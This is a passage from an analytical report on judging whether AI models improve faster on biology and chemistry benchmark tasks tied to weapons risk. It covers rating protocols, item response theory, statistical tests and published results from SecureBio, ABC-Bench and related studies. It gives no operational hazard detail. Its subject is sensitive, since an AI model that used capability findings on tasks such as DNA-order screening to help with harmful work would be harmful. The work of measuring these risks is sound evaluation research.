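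The study's other limitations would affect any rating exercise. The experts saw the tasks in order of increasing difficulty, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task. They made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a task once or consistently. They also asked how strong the company's defences were and how much time the criminals had.

These numbers are also an imperfect guide to individual tasks, because the experts estimated what a model could do if a given task were the *hardest* it could solve. Each number therefore reflects a general level of ability as well as the content of the task. The method is also slow. At 15 minutes per task, each expert would need 125 hours to assess a benchmark of 500 tasks.

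Righetti's report gives a comparable estimate for biology, a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic caused by the kind of attack in his scenario. This rises to about 1% if AI systems help many more science graduates with the laboratory work and also help attackers plan the operation. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and gave somewhat lower median estimates, 0.1% without that AI help and 0.6% with it.

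The similar medians modestly support Righetti's estimates, since the reviewers worked with his model and could have repeated its mistakes. His 90% range for the higher estimate runs from 0.15% to about 13%. The result also depends on what people could achieve with AI help, so applying it to a benchmark requires judging how well success on the tasks predicts that.

### A protocol for rating tasks

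For a large benchmark, the best main method is to rate tasks against a path to harm, because it produces a reason that other specialists can check. The kind of knowledge and the demand profile are useful additional labels. Estimates from a risk model are worth the expense for a small number of important tasks. A careful rating exercise would go as follows:

1. Write down the scenarios, including the attackers' skills, money and time, and the defences they face.
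2. Define each level of the rating scale, with an example task for each.
3. Remove model results, difficulty estimates and human solve times from the material that raters will see. Show each rater the tasks in a different random order.
4. Have at least two specialists rate each task separately and give a short reason.
5. Calculate how well these first ratings agree. Then let the raters discuss their differences and revise their ratings, without requiring them to reach a consensus.
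6. Save both sets of ratings, the cut-off for a risk-relevant task and the rule for handling disagreements in a dated file. Do this before anyone calculates the gains.

Hiding the results from raters reduces bias but won't remove it, because specialists who follow AI closely may already know which tasks models tend to fail, or may recognise a difficult task themselves. The analyst should ask raters what they knew beforehand and check whether the relevance ratings rise with difficulty. If they do, the dangerous steps may be harder, or the raters may have judged tasks more relevant because they looked hard. The raters' written reasons can help the analyst tell which explanation is right.

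Percentage agreement can be misleading when few tasks are relevant. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 tasks as relevant, but only five of those tasks are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, which is 90% agreement. Yet they agree on only a third of the 15 tasks that at least one of them marked as relevant.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two raters, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

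κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters had chosen their ten tasks at random, they would both mark a task as relevant 1% of the time and both mark it as irrelevant 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A report should give both kappa and the raw counts, because kappa alone doesn't show which kind of task caused the disagreement.

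### Three invented tasks

Suppose the scenario involves one person with a basic science degree and no laboratory training, and the barrier is the practical skill of keeping a living culture going. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

- **0:** The task has no connection to the barrier.
- **1:** It covers background that the person could easily find elsewhere.
- **2:** It tests a skill that the barrier depends on, in a related setting.
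- **3:** It closely reproduces the step itself.

Tasks rated 2 or 3 count as risk-relevant. Two specialists rate these tasks separately:

| Task | Kind of knowledge | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country where Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine. | Textbook fact | 0 | 0 |
| Use a photo and a day's notes to work out why a jar of baker's yeast has stopped growing. | Practical know-how | 2 | 1 |
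| Work out how twelve extinct moths were related from descriptions of damaged specimens. | Specialist reasoning | 0 | 0 |

The vaccine question contains the most alarming word, but it gets 0 because it is unrelated to the barrier. The moth task also gets 0, though it may be the hardest of the three. Only the yeast task tests the relevant skill, even though yeast is harmless and the task's wording isn't alarming.

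The raters disagree about how much the yeast task shows. Rater 1 argues that untrained people struggle to find out why a culture has failed. Rater 2 points out that yeast is easy to grow and that home bakers have written plenty of advice about it. Both keep their ratings after discussing the task. The analyst records the task as disputed and plans to calculate the gains twice, once counting it as risk-relevant and once not.

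The analyst looks at the results only after the raters have finished. The older models solved the vaccine question but failed the yeast and moth tasks, while the newest models solve all three. Both gains are on hard tasks, but only the yeast task might be risk-relevant, depending on how the analyst counts it. If the raters had known that the newest models had solved the moth task, they might have argued that classifying species is a useful skill for a biologist and rated the task higher.

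## Testing whether gains concentrate on risk-relevant tasks

Once the tasks have difficulty estimates and risk labels, one can calculate the share of the total gain that falls on risk-relevant tasks. This share can be high even if models have improved equally at everything, because the gain on a task depends partly on how much room there was to improve on it.

### Concentration that comes from arithmetic

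Take the five tasks from the section on difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1.5, and suppose that a model's ability rises from 0 to 1.5. The two-parameter formula, which turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success, predicts these gains:

| Difficulty | Chance at ability 0 | Chance at ability 1.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
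| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded chances.) The model's single ability rose by the same amount for every task, but the tasks with difficulties of 0 and 0.75 account for 73% of the total gain. The easiest and hardest together account for only 5%.

The gain is always largest on a task whose difficulty is halfway between the old and new abilities, which here is 0.75. The success curve is steepest where ability equals difficulty, so a rise in ability centred on the task's difficulty covers the steepest part of the curve. We should therefore expect ordinary, general progress to produce the largest gains on tasks somewhat above the older models' level.

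A larger example shows how this can produce an alarming result about risk. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the average success rates of two model generations are:

| Tasks | Older models | Newer models | Extra tasks solved | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 97% | 99% | 1.2 | 10% |
| 30 middling | 30% | 65% | 10.5 | 86% |
| 10 very hard | 0% | 5% | 0.5 | 4% |

Specialists label 20 of the 30 middling tasks, and no other tasks, as risk-relevant. Those 20 tasks make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for 7 of the 12.2 extra tasks solved, or 57% of the gain. However, success on them rose from 30% to 65%, the same as on the other ten middling tasks. If the specialists had labelled 20 easy tasks instead, their share of the gain would have been about 3%.

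The 57% figure is still useful. The newer models succeed on the risk-relevant tasks more than twice as often as the older ones, which may matter a great deal for a decision about safeguards. But the figure doesn't show that models are improving faster at dangerous work than at harmless work of the same difficulty.

### Comparing tasks of equal difficulty

The simplest way to test whether models improved faster on risk-relevant tasks is to compare gains on those tasks with gains on other tasks in the same difficulty band. In the example, the risk-relevant and other middling tasks both gained 35 points, so the difference is zero. If the newer models had solved 75% of the risk-relevant tasks and 65% of the other middling tasks, the excess gain would be 10 points. The easy and very hard tasks can't contribute to this comparison because none of them is risk-relevant.

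With enough models, an analyst can predict the gain on each task instead of using broad bands:

1. Estimate every task's difficulty and discrimination from the older models' results.
2. Estimate the newer models' abilities using only tasks that are not risk-relevant.
3. Use those estimates to predict how often the newer models will solve each risk-relevant task.
4. Subtract the predicted success rates from the actual ones.
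5. Make the same comparison on harmless tasks of equal difficulty that were left out of step 2, in case the predictions are too low for all tasks.

The second step leaves out the risk-relevant tasks because unusually large gains on them would otherwise raise the ability estimates, and therefore the predictions, hiding part of the excess.

Suppose the newer models' ability on harmless tasks is 1.5, so the formula predicts a 75% success rate on a risk-relevant task with a difficulty of 0.75. If they actually solve it 85% of the time, their success rate is 10 percentage points higher than predicted, and their odds of success are nearly twice as high as predicted.

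Psychometricians call this kind of difference differential item functioning. A task functions differently in two groups if test-takers with the same ability have different chances of success depending on their group. As *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* explains, the classical test first has to match the groups on ability, because a stronger group will do better on most tasks anyway. Here the groups are the older and newer generations of models, and we can add a term for the difference to the usual formula:

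ln(P / (1 − P)) = *a*(θ − *b*) + δ*NR*

*N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. *R* is 1 for a risk-relevant task and 0 for any other. The extra term therefore applies only when a newer model attempts a risk-relevant task. If δ is zero, the newer models' general improvement fully explains their gains on these tasks. In the example above, δ is about 0.6.

Estimating a single δ for all the risk-relevant tasks is a better main test than estimating a separate δ for each task. If an analyst tested 200 tasks separately at the usual 5% level, about ten would seem to function differently by chance alone.

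The harmless tasks also need to measure the same thing in both generations. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes this property, measurement invariance, as necessary for valid comparisons between populations. If many harmless tasks also function differently between generations, they are a poor basis for matching models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes the use of differential item functioning to compare model families as "still nascent".

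Exact matching is also impossible for the newest flagship models if they are stronger than every older model. Predictions for them depend on the success curve holding beyond the older models' range. Some smaller new models, however, may be about as strong overall as an earlier flagship. If they do better than that flagship on risk-relevant tasks, this is more direct evidence of a difference between generations.

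Another difficulty is that models may have several abilities that improve at different rates. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three abilities and Ilic found one, while Epoch AI later found two. It attributes such disagreements partly to changes in the models researchers test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a single ability estimate for each model to predict scores on whole benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, its predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation. This is useful, but errors on particular types of task could still be large.

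This could easily produce a false finding about risk. Suppose the newer models have improved mainly at reading diagrams, and many risk-relevant tasks contain diagrams. The models would then beat the predictions on those tasks even if the hazardous content played no part in the gain. The comparison tasks should therefore match the risk-relevant tasks in subject and required skills, as well as difficulty. A question about troubleshooting a virus culture should be compared with one about troubleshooting a harmless culture, rather than with an equally difficult algebra problem.

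A larger gain on risk-relevant tasks than on well-matched comparison tasks doesn't establish why the gains differ. The developer may have trained the newer models on more biology, but they may also have seen the answers or refused fewer questions.

### Choosing tasks before measuring gains

An analyst who uses the same results to choose hard tasks and to measure gains can find progress where there is none. Suppose an older model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It attempts each task once and fails 50, which the analyst labels as hard. A newer model with the same ability would solve, on average, 25 of those 50 tasks, so the success rate on hard tasks would appear to rise from 0% to 50%.

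| Tasks | Older model | Newer model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 labelled hard | 0% | About 50% | 50-point gain |
| 50 labelled easy | 100% | About 50% | 50-point loss |

The older model failed the "hard" tasks by chance, so its score on them would probably rise if it were run again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Using a fresh set of the older model's runs as the baseline would remove the effect, because the older model would also solve about half of each group the second time.

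Fresh runs remove the effect of luck in particular attempts, but a task may still look hard because the few models used to estimate its difficulty share a gap in their training. It is therefore safer to divide the older models into two sets, one to estimate difficulty and the other to provide the baseline. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used a similar split to test whether a few tasks could stand in for a whole benchmark. It chose the tasks using 75% of the models, checked the results on the remaining 25%, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

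The analyst should choose tasks and estimate their difficulty without using the newer models' results. Keeping tasks because the newest models solve them inflates the measured gain. Pooling older and newer models' results to estimate difficulty causes a less obvious problem. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 3,773 biology and chemistry questions from the pass rates of all 12 models it tested, which is reasonable for ranking the models but less suitable for measuring gains.

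Suppose six older and six newer models attempt two tasks. All the older models fail the first task, and all the newer ones pass it. Three models from each generation pass the second. Both tasks have a combined pass rate of 50%, so they appear equally difficult by that measure. But the first was far harder for the older models and shows the largest possible gain, while the second shows none.

### Putting an interval on the result

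Return to the case where the 20 risk-relevant tasks gained 10 points more than the ten other middling tasks. Gains vary from task to task, so some of this difference could be luck. If their standard deviation is 20 points in each group, the standard error of the difference is:

20 × √(1/20 + 1/10) ≈ 7.7 points

The 95% interval is roughly −5 to 25 points, which is the difference plus or minus about twice the standard error. This result is compatible with no excess and with a very large one. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 120 tasks in each group, which may be more than a benchmark has at the right level of difficulty.

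The calculation also assumes that every task is independent evidence. Jin and colleagues found many near-duplicates in a separate set of 200 open-ended questions. The 66 questions from ProtocolQA formed 28 distinct groups, so the whole set had the equivalent of 162 distinct questions. An interval that counts all 200 as independent should be about 11% wider. Jin and colleagues didn't check their bank of 3,773 questions for duplicates.

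A bootstrap can take such groups into account. The analyst groups related tasks, then draws groups at random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original. The analyst calculates the excess gain in that sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

Models can be related too, especially those from the same developer. An interval based only on resampling tasks applies only to the models in the table. To make a claim about a whole generation, the analyst also needs to know how much the result varies between developers. With only four or five developers, resampling them gives an unreliable interval, so it is better to leave out each developer in turn and report all the results. If the excess disappears without one developer's models, the finding applies to that developer and not to the whole generation.

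Another check is a permutation test, in which the analyst shuffles the risk labels among tasks in the same difficulty band and recalculates the difference, again several thousand times. If only 1% of the shuffles produce an excess as large as the real one, chance assignment of the labels is an unlikely explanation. Near-duplicate tasks should share a label in each shuffle.

### Are these just tests of general ability?

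A model's score on a safety benchmark may mostly reflect its general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this for a wide range of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score. For their 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in the ordinary benchmarks. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking.

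Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. For example, the correlation was 82% for a test of ethical knowledge and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in general ability as improvements in safety.

Hazardous knowledge, as measured by the multiple-choice test WMDP, rose closely with general ability. Ren and colleagues reported correlations between WMDP scores and general ability of −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. These are negative because they scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, which gave models with more hazardous knowledge lower scores.

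Gains on risk-relevant tasks may therefore just be part of general progress. If so, they aren't evidence that models have developed a special talent for dangerous work, but they still matter. A model that helps someone make a weapon because it is good at science in general is no safer than one with a narrow talent for weapons. Ren and colleagues themselves conclude that the potential for misuse grows as models become more capable.

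Their correlations also can't rule out an excess gain on risk-relevant tasks. Suppose four models, from oldest to newest, have these scores:

| | Older 1 | Older 2 | Newer 1 | Newer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Risk-relevant tasks | 40% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The models rank in the same order on both sets of tasks, so the rank correlation is perfect. But the average gain between generations is 20 points on the general tasks and 40 on the risk-relevant ones. The models in the study also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024. General ability likely determines most of the ranking across such a wide range, and might explain less of the difference between today's frontier models.

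Jin and colleagues later tested commercial models released between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 304 of their 3,773 questions as specific to hazards, and most of the rest as background science. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the hazard-specific questions as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.93. This supports the earlier finding that models with more background science knowledge also tend to have more hazard-specific knowledge.

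The gains were less uniform. These are the changes between an earlier and a later flagship from three developers, calculated from the accuracies that Jin and colleagues publish:

| Models compared | Gain on all questions | Gain on hazard-specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 | 15.9 points | 8.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |

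Only the DeepSeek models gained more on the hazard-specific questions. The difference could be due to chance, since each score on 304 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The results don't suggest that every developer's models are improving especially fast at hazardous knowledge.

These results are weak evidence either way, because the two sets of questions are not matched. The models scored 3.8 points lower on average on the hazard-specific questions. Of those 304 questions, 265 are about chemistry, compared with about half of the full set. Jin and colleagues also counted empty replies as wrong, so a provider's filters could have reduced the measured gains. A better test would compare each hazard-specific question with background questions in the same subject that the older models found equally hard.

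### How the choice of scale changes the answer

The gains reported so far in this section are mostly in percentage points. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so we can't say that one improvement is twice as large as another. A rise from 20% to 30% on a test may represent much more or much less progress than a rise from 80% to 90%.

The 100-task example shows how much this matters. Here are the same results in three different units:

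| Tasks | Success rate | Rise in points | Fall in failures | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 97% to 99% | 2 | 67% | 1.1 |
| 30 middling | 30% to 65% | 35 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 10 very hard | 0% to 5% | 5 | 5% | No finite value |

The medium-difficulty tasks improved most in percentage points. The easy tasks improved most in the share of failures eliminated, since newer models fail them a third as often. The very hard tasks improved most in log-odds, the scale that item response theory uses, because their success rate rose from zero and any such rise is infinitely large on that scale.

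Each of these units can suit a particular purpose. An attack that needs 50 steps in a row succeeds about 22% of the time if each step has a 97% chance of success, and about 61% of the time if each has a 99% chance. A two-point gain on easy tasks could therefore matter more than a much larger gain on a task that the attack doesn't require.

Fitting an ability scale doesn't solve the problem. Lewis points out that the size of each interval on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on the curve assumed to relate ability to score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the usual S-shaped curve puts 27% and 50% one unit apart, and 27% and 88% three units apart. A different curve would give different intervals and might fit the data equally well. Lewis cites *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which a clipped straight line fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve.

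He makes a similar argument about time horizons, which the research organisation METR uses to measure progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to these minutes, the step between the two models would be larger than all the progress that led to Opus 4.5. The same step is about 1.3 doublings.

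Lewis is right that statements such as "most of the gain fell on hard tasks" depend on the unit. The matched comparison depends on it much less. If two groups of tasks both start at 30%, and one reaches 75% while the other reaches 65%, the first has gained more on any scale that keeps scores in the same order, although the size of the difference varies with the scale. Lewis accepts that benchmark scores can usually show which model is better, but not by how much.

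This protection weakens when tasks in the same band start from very different success rates, so narrow bands are better if there are enough tasks to fill them. The analyst should also choose the main unit before seeing the gains and publish the original success rates so others can recalculate the result. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* suggests tracking specific milestones instead of reducing them to one number. For example, an analyst might report that no older model could find the error in a certain type of protocol and that three newer ones can.

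### Which measures of progress have accelerated

The unit also affects claims that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures:

| Measure | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Strong |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Strong |
| An index built from several mathematics benchmarks | Strong |
| An index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test | None |

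Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity. It fitted each trend to the earlier results, checked how well the trend predicted results from the next six months, then added another result and repeated both steps. It also tested whether removing individual results changed which trend did best.

For the three measures that accelerated, two separate straight lines predicted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier types. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several curves also predicted the data well, so the analysis is good evidence of faster progress on these measures but doesn't establish an exact growth rate.

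Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 may differ because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The analysis also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the speed of progress.

Lewis offers a rival explanation for the acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. By his calculation, these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Steady progress could then look faster because the tests had changed. METR's measure may have a similar problem, since it combines a set of very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark, so a change in the mix of tests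 can't affect it.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because newer benchmarks could separate models more sharply while the index still measured progress correctly. Refitting the index on only the earlier or later benchmarks might help decide between the explanations. He didn't try this because he expected the remaining data to be too sparse to reveal any change. Running every model on the same fixed set of tasks would avoid the problem, and the response matrix makes this possible.

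We can't infer much about biology or chemistry from either explanation. According to Epoch AI, the measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results. Progress may have been slower on tasks whose answers are harder to check, such as judging whether a laboratory protocol would work.

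## What biology and chemistry benchmarks show

In RAND's August report, Ellison and colleagues examined what AI models can do now that earlier ones could not. They applied item response theory and an interpretive taxonomy to benchmark data and compared generations of models. RAND's public summary gives their conclusions but doesn't name the benchmarks or models, define the taxonomy's categories, or include task counts or effect sizes. Readers can't tell from the summary whether the "many" tasks it calls uninformative are a third of the total or nearly all of them, or whether the gains on hard tasks were larger than general progress would produce.

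Several other studies provide evidence on parts of the finding, although their authors had different aims. All measure isolated skills. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, calls such tests "snapshots" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), because testing the risk of an attack from end to end is so hard.

### Tests that no longer separate models

The claim that many tasks are no longer informative has the best independent support. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, running each model ten times on each. Scores levelled off on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, and on the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP.

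These scores levelled off well below 100%, which Justen takes as a sign of both saturation and errors in the benchmarks. On WMDP, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The roughly 13% it missed could be questions that are too hard for it, questions with wrong answer keys, or a mixture. An average score can't distinguish these, so the plateaus show that the benchmarks as a whole no longer separate the best models, but not that models have mastered everything in them.

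Saturation also occurs on biology tests that have nothing to do with weapons, so it is not specific to dual-use tasks. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, reports that current frontier models have mostly saturated BixBench, which asks AI agents to analyse biological data.

Some reports overstate saturation, though. In June 2025, Epoch AI wrote that the publicly described benchmarks for biological risk "have all rapidly saturated", including those designed to test practical laboratory skills. Models had by then outscored human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but the best score was only about 44%, and it has risen since. Justen likewise found that several models matched or beat experts on the biology part of GPQA and on LAB-Bench's questions about DNA cloning. A score above the experts' average shows that a model is strong, but the test may still distinguish it from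 other models.

### Gains on difficult virology questions

On the text-only part of the VCT, the best score in Justen's study more than quadrupled, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. The best scores on GPQA's biology questions and on two parts of LAB-Bench more than doubled over the same period.

The ratio of later to earlier scores doesn't show that models improved twice as fast at dual-use virology as at general biology, because it depends on how low the early scores could be. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%, so a rise from guessing to a perfect score is only fourfold. VCT questions ask for every correct statement, which makes them much harder to guess, so early scores could be very low and later ones many times higher. A fourfold rise from 10% to 40% also adds fewer correct answers than a twofold rise from 40% to 80%.

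Part of the gain also came from letting models reason for longer. Justen found that this usually raised scores for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but prompting models to think step by step made little difference.

VCT scores have kept rising since 2025, but sources differ on how much. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that when SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the test, o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a third-party tracker, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, the highest it had recorded. A month later, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gave 55% to 61% for the latest models.

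The test has 322 questions, so a rise from 43.8% to 52% means about 26 more correct answers, and a rise from 43.8% to 61% means about 55 more. Newer models, different settings or a text-only version of the test could explain why the press figures are higher, so a single trend line through all these scores would be unreliable.

The newest models also score close together. The three Claude models that Anthropic compared in September scored within four points of each other and still got about two-fifths of the answers wrong. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, this is stagnation rather than saturation, unless many of the questions the models missed are faulty.

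The VCT supports the claim that models have improved on difficult tasks with a plausible link to harm. It has no harmless tasks for comparison, so it cannot show whether models improved more on these tasks than on equally hard harmless ones.

### Hazardous and ordinary biology in the same format

SecureBio has written two other tests modelled on the VCT, and together the three come closest to such a comparison. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The VCT covers virology methods with dual-use potential, but leaves out general methods and overtly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. Another SecureBio test, World Class Bio, has 96 open questions on rare knowledge from many fields of biology.

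SecureBio ran the pre-release GPT-5.5 on all four:

| Test | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MBCT | Ordinary laboratory methods | 56.2% |
| VCT | Dual-use virology methods | 52.0% |
| HPCT | Pathogens of high concern | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio | Rare expert knowledge | 53.2% |

The model did best on the most hazardous subject, so the questions on that subject were not unusually hard for it. But nobody matched the questions for difficulty across subjects, and the VCT includes images while the MBCT and HPCT are text-only. The table also covers only one model at one point in time, so it can't show where gains were largest.

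SecureBio gives margins of 0.6 points or less, but these understate the uncertainty in the differences because they seem to reflect only the variation between repeated runs. With 322 questions, the choice of questions alone could add a standard error of up to 2.8 points. The eight-point gap between the HPCT and the MBCT may be real, but the smaller gaps in the table could easily disappear with a different set of questions.

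Measuring gains would require scores from older models on the same tests, but refusals make those scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused over half of the MBCT and over 90% of the HPCT. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the HPCT and did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. If it got 66% of those right, counting refusals as failures would lower its score to 43%, and GPT-5.5 would seem to have gained 22 points on the most hazardous questions.

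Developers could solve much of this problem by letting SecureBio test older models with their content filters off, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. An analyst could then pair HPCT questions with MBCT questions that the older models answered equally well, and compare the gains on each set. The tests share a format and an author, so this would be much better than comparing two unrelated benchmarks.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.5, is better than GPT-5.4 on World Class Bio, because GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, against 53.2% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4's score on the whole test would be 48% if it had failed every question it refused, and 64% if it had solved them all.

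Comparisons with human experts don't help to rank recent models either, because a model that beats every expert can't get a higher percentile. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on the VCT, the MBCT and the HPCT, and every expert on World Class Bio except one who had answered only two questions. Earlier OpenAI models had already reached the 100th percentile on every test except the VCT.

SecureBio therefore also had three biologists question GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total. In one exchange, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study, then interpreted two of the study's figures more completely than GPT-5.4 had. This suggests a gain in scientific reasoning that the test scores may not reflect. However, this is a single case, and GPT-5.5 also misread a published paper and defended its mistake until an expert pointed it out.

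SecureBio has since collected its results in a public dashboard that covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures. SecureBio runs its tests with identical settings, which avoids several of the problems of copying scores from launch reports. Its main conclusions are that frontier models have passed the human experts and that biological capabilities are still rising. The dashboard's Bio Capabilities Index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it tracks overall progress in biology rather than gains on particular tasks.

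### Tasks that require tools

Written questions test what a model knows, while *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can use software to complete biological tasks. One task is to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and assemble, and another is to write code for a liquid-handling robot. The most hazardous task concerns the screening of DNA orders. The team recommends restricting this capability for all users, while allowing tiered access to the other two.

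Eight models attempted each task ten times. For comparison, biologists with at least two years of Python experience spent 175 hours on the tasks, with a limit of five hours for each one. Partial answers earned partial credit, and these average scores leave out refusals:

| | Fragment design | Order screening | Robot code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (over half refused) | Over 90% refused | 0.93 |
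| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (over half refused) | All refused | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (over half refused) | All refused | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | All refused | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

These results look a lot like RAND's finding. At least one model has a perfect score on each of the two less hazardous tasks, while scores on the most hazardous task still differ widely among the four models that attempted it, from 0.39 to 0.78.

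The similarity is weak evidence for a link between gains and danger, though, because the most hazardous task is also the most unusual. Fragment design and robot programming have well-documented methods that models could have learned from. The team attributes the lower scores on the screening task to its lack of a published protocol. A model might do just as badly on a harmless design problem that nobody had written about. ABC-Bench includes no such problem, so it can't separate the effect of danger from that of novelty.

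The benchmark also provides little evidence about gains between model generations. In the Claude Sonnet line, the score on the robot task rose from 0.51 for Sonnet 4 to 1.00 for Sonnet 4.6. On the screening task, Sonnet 4 scored 0.39 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The clearest gain is therefore on one of the less hazardous tasks, and these runs can't show whether Sonnet 4.6 would have gained more on the screening task. SecureBio later tested the pre-release GPT-5.5, which matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but didn't set a record on any.

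The human scores probably understate what experts can do. The tasks were coding problems, but an expert would normally use dedicated DNA design software or work by hand. Several participants made programming errors, and Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues think earlier feedback would have raised the participants' scores. All the models beat the median expert on every task they answered, but they might not beat a well-equipped specialist who could choose the method.

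The simulated robot task may also have understated what models can do. In a separate test, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a real laboratory robot, and a person relayed any error messages to the model. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three trials, a higher success rate than in the simulation. The team suspects that the model didn't always check its work in the simulator, but in the laboratory it had to keep correcting the code until it ran.

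A different RAND project found that models did worse when questions involved a realistic setting. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, asked seven models to choose specialised software for biological work. Many scored at or near 80% when the question only described a function, such as designing a protein. All seven scored lower when they had to choose a tool for a specific scenario within a larger biological project.

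Refusals explain only part of the drop, since models that answered nearly every question also did noticeably worse on the scenarios. The scenarios were designed to add context as well as some risk, so the lower scores don't show that hazardous content made the questions harder. In two further case studies, the models could operate biological design tools, but most didn't do so consistently. Lee and colleagues found that adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help.

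That study supports the view that some tasks plausibly linked to harm remain unsolved. It doesn't measure gains from one model generation to the next or include harmless scenarios of equal difficulty.

### Hard biology that nobody chose for its risk

If models are also making large gains on hard but harmless biology, gains on hazardous tasks may just be part of general progress. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench provides some evidence of this. In each task, a model receives real biological data, such as DNA or RNA sequences, and must answer a question that has an objective answer, such as which organ a sample of cells came from. The model can install software and use public databases, and it is graded only on its final answer.

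Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) divides the benchmark's 99 questions by whether people could solve them. Up to five experts attempted each question, and 76 questions were solved by at least one expert. Nobody solved the other 23. Anthropic had already removed four more unsolved questions because they were faulty.

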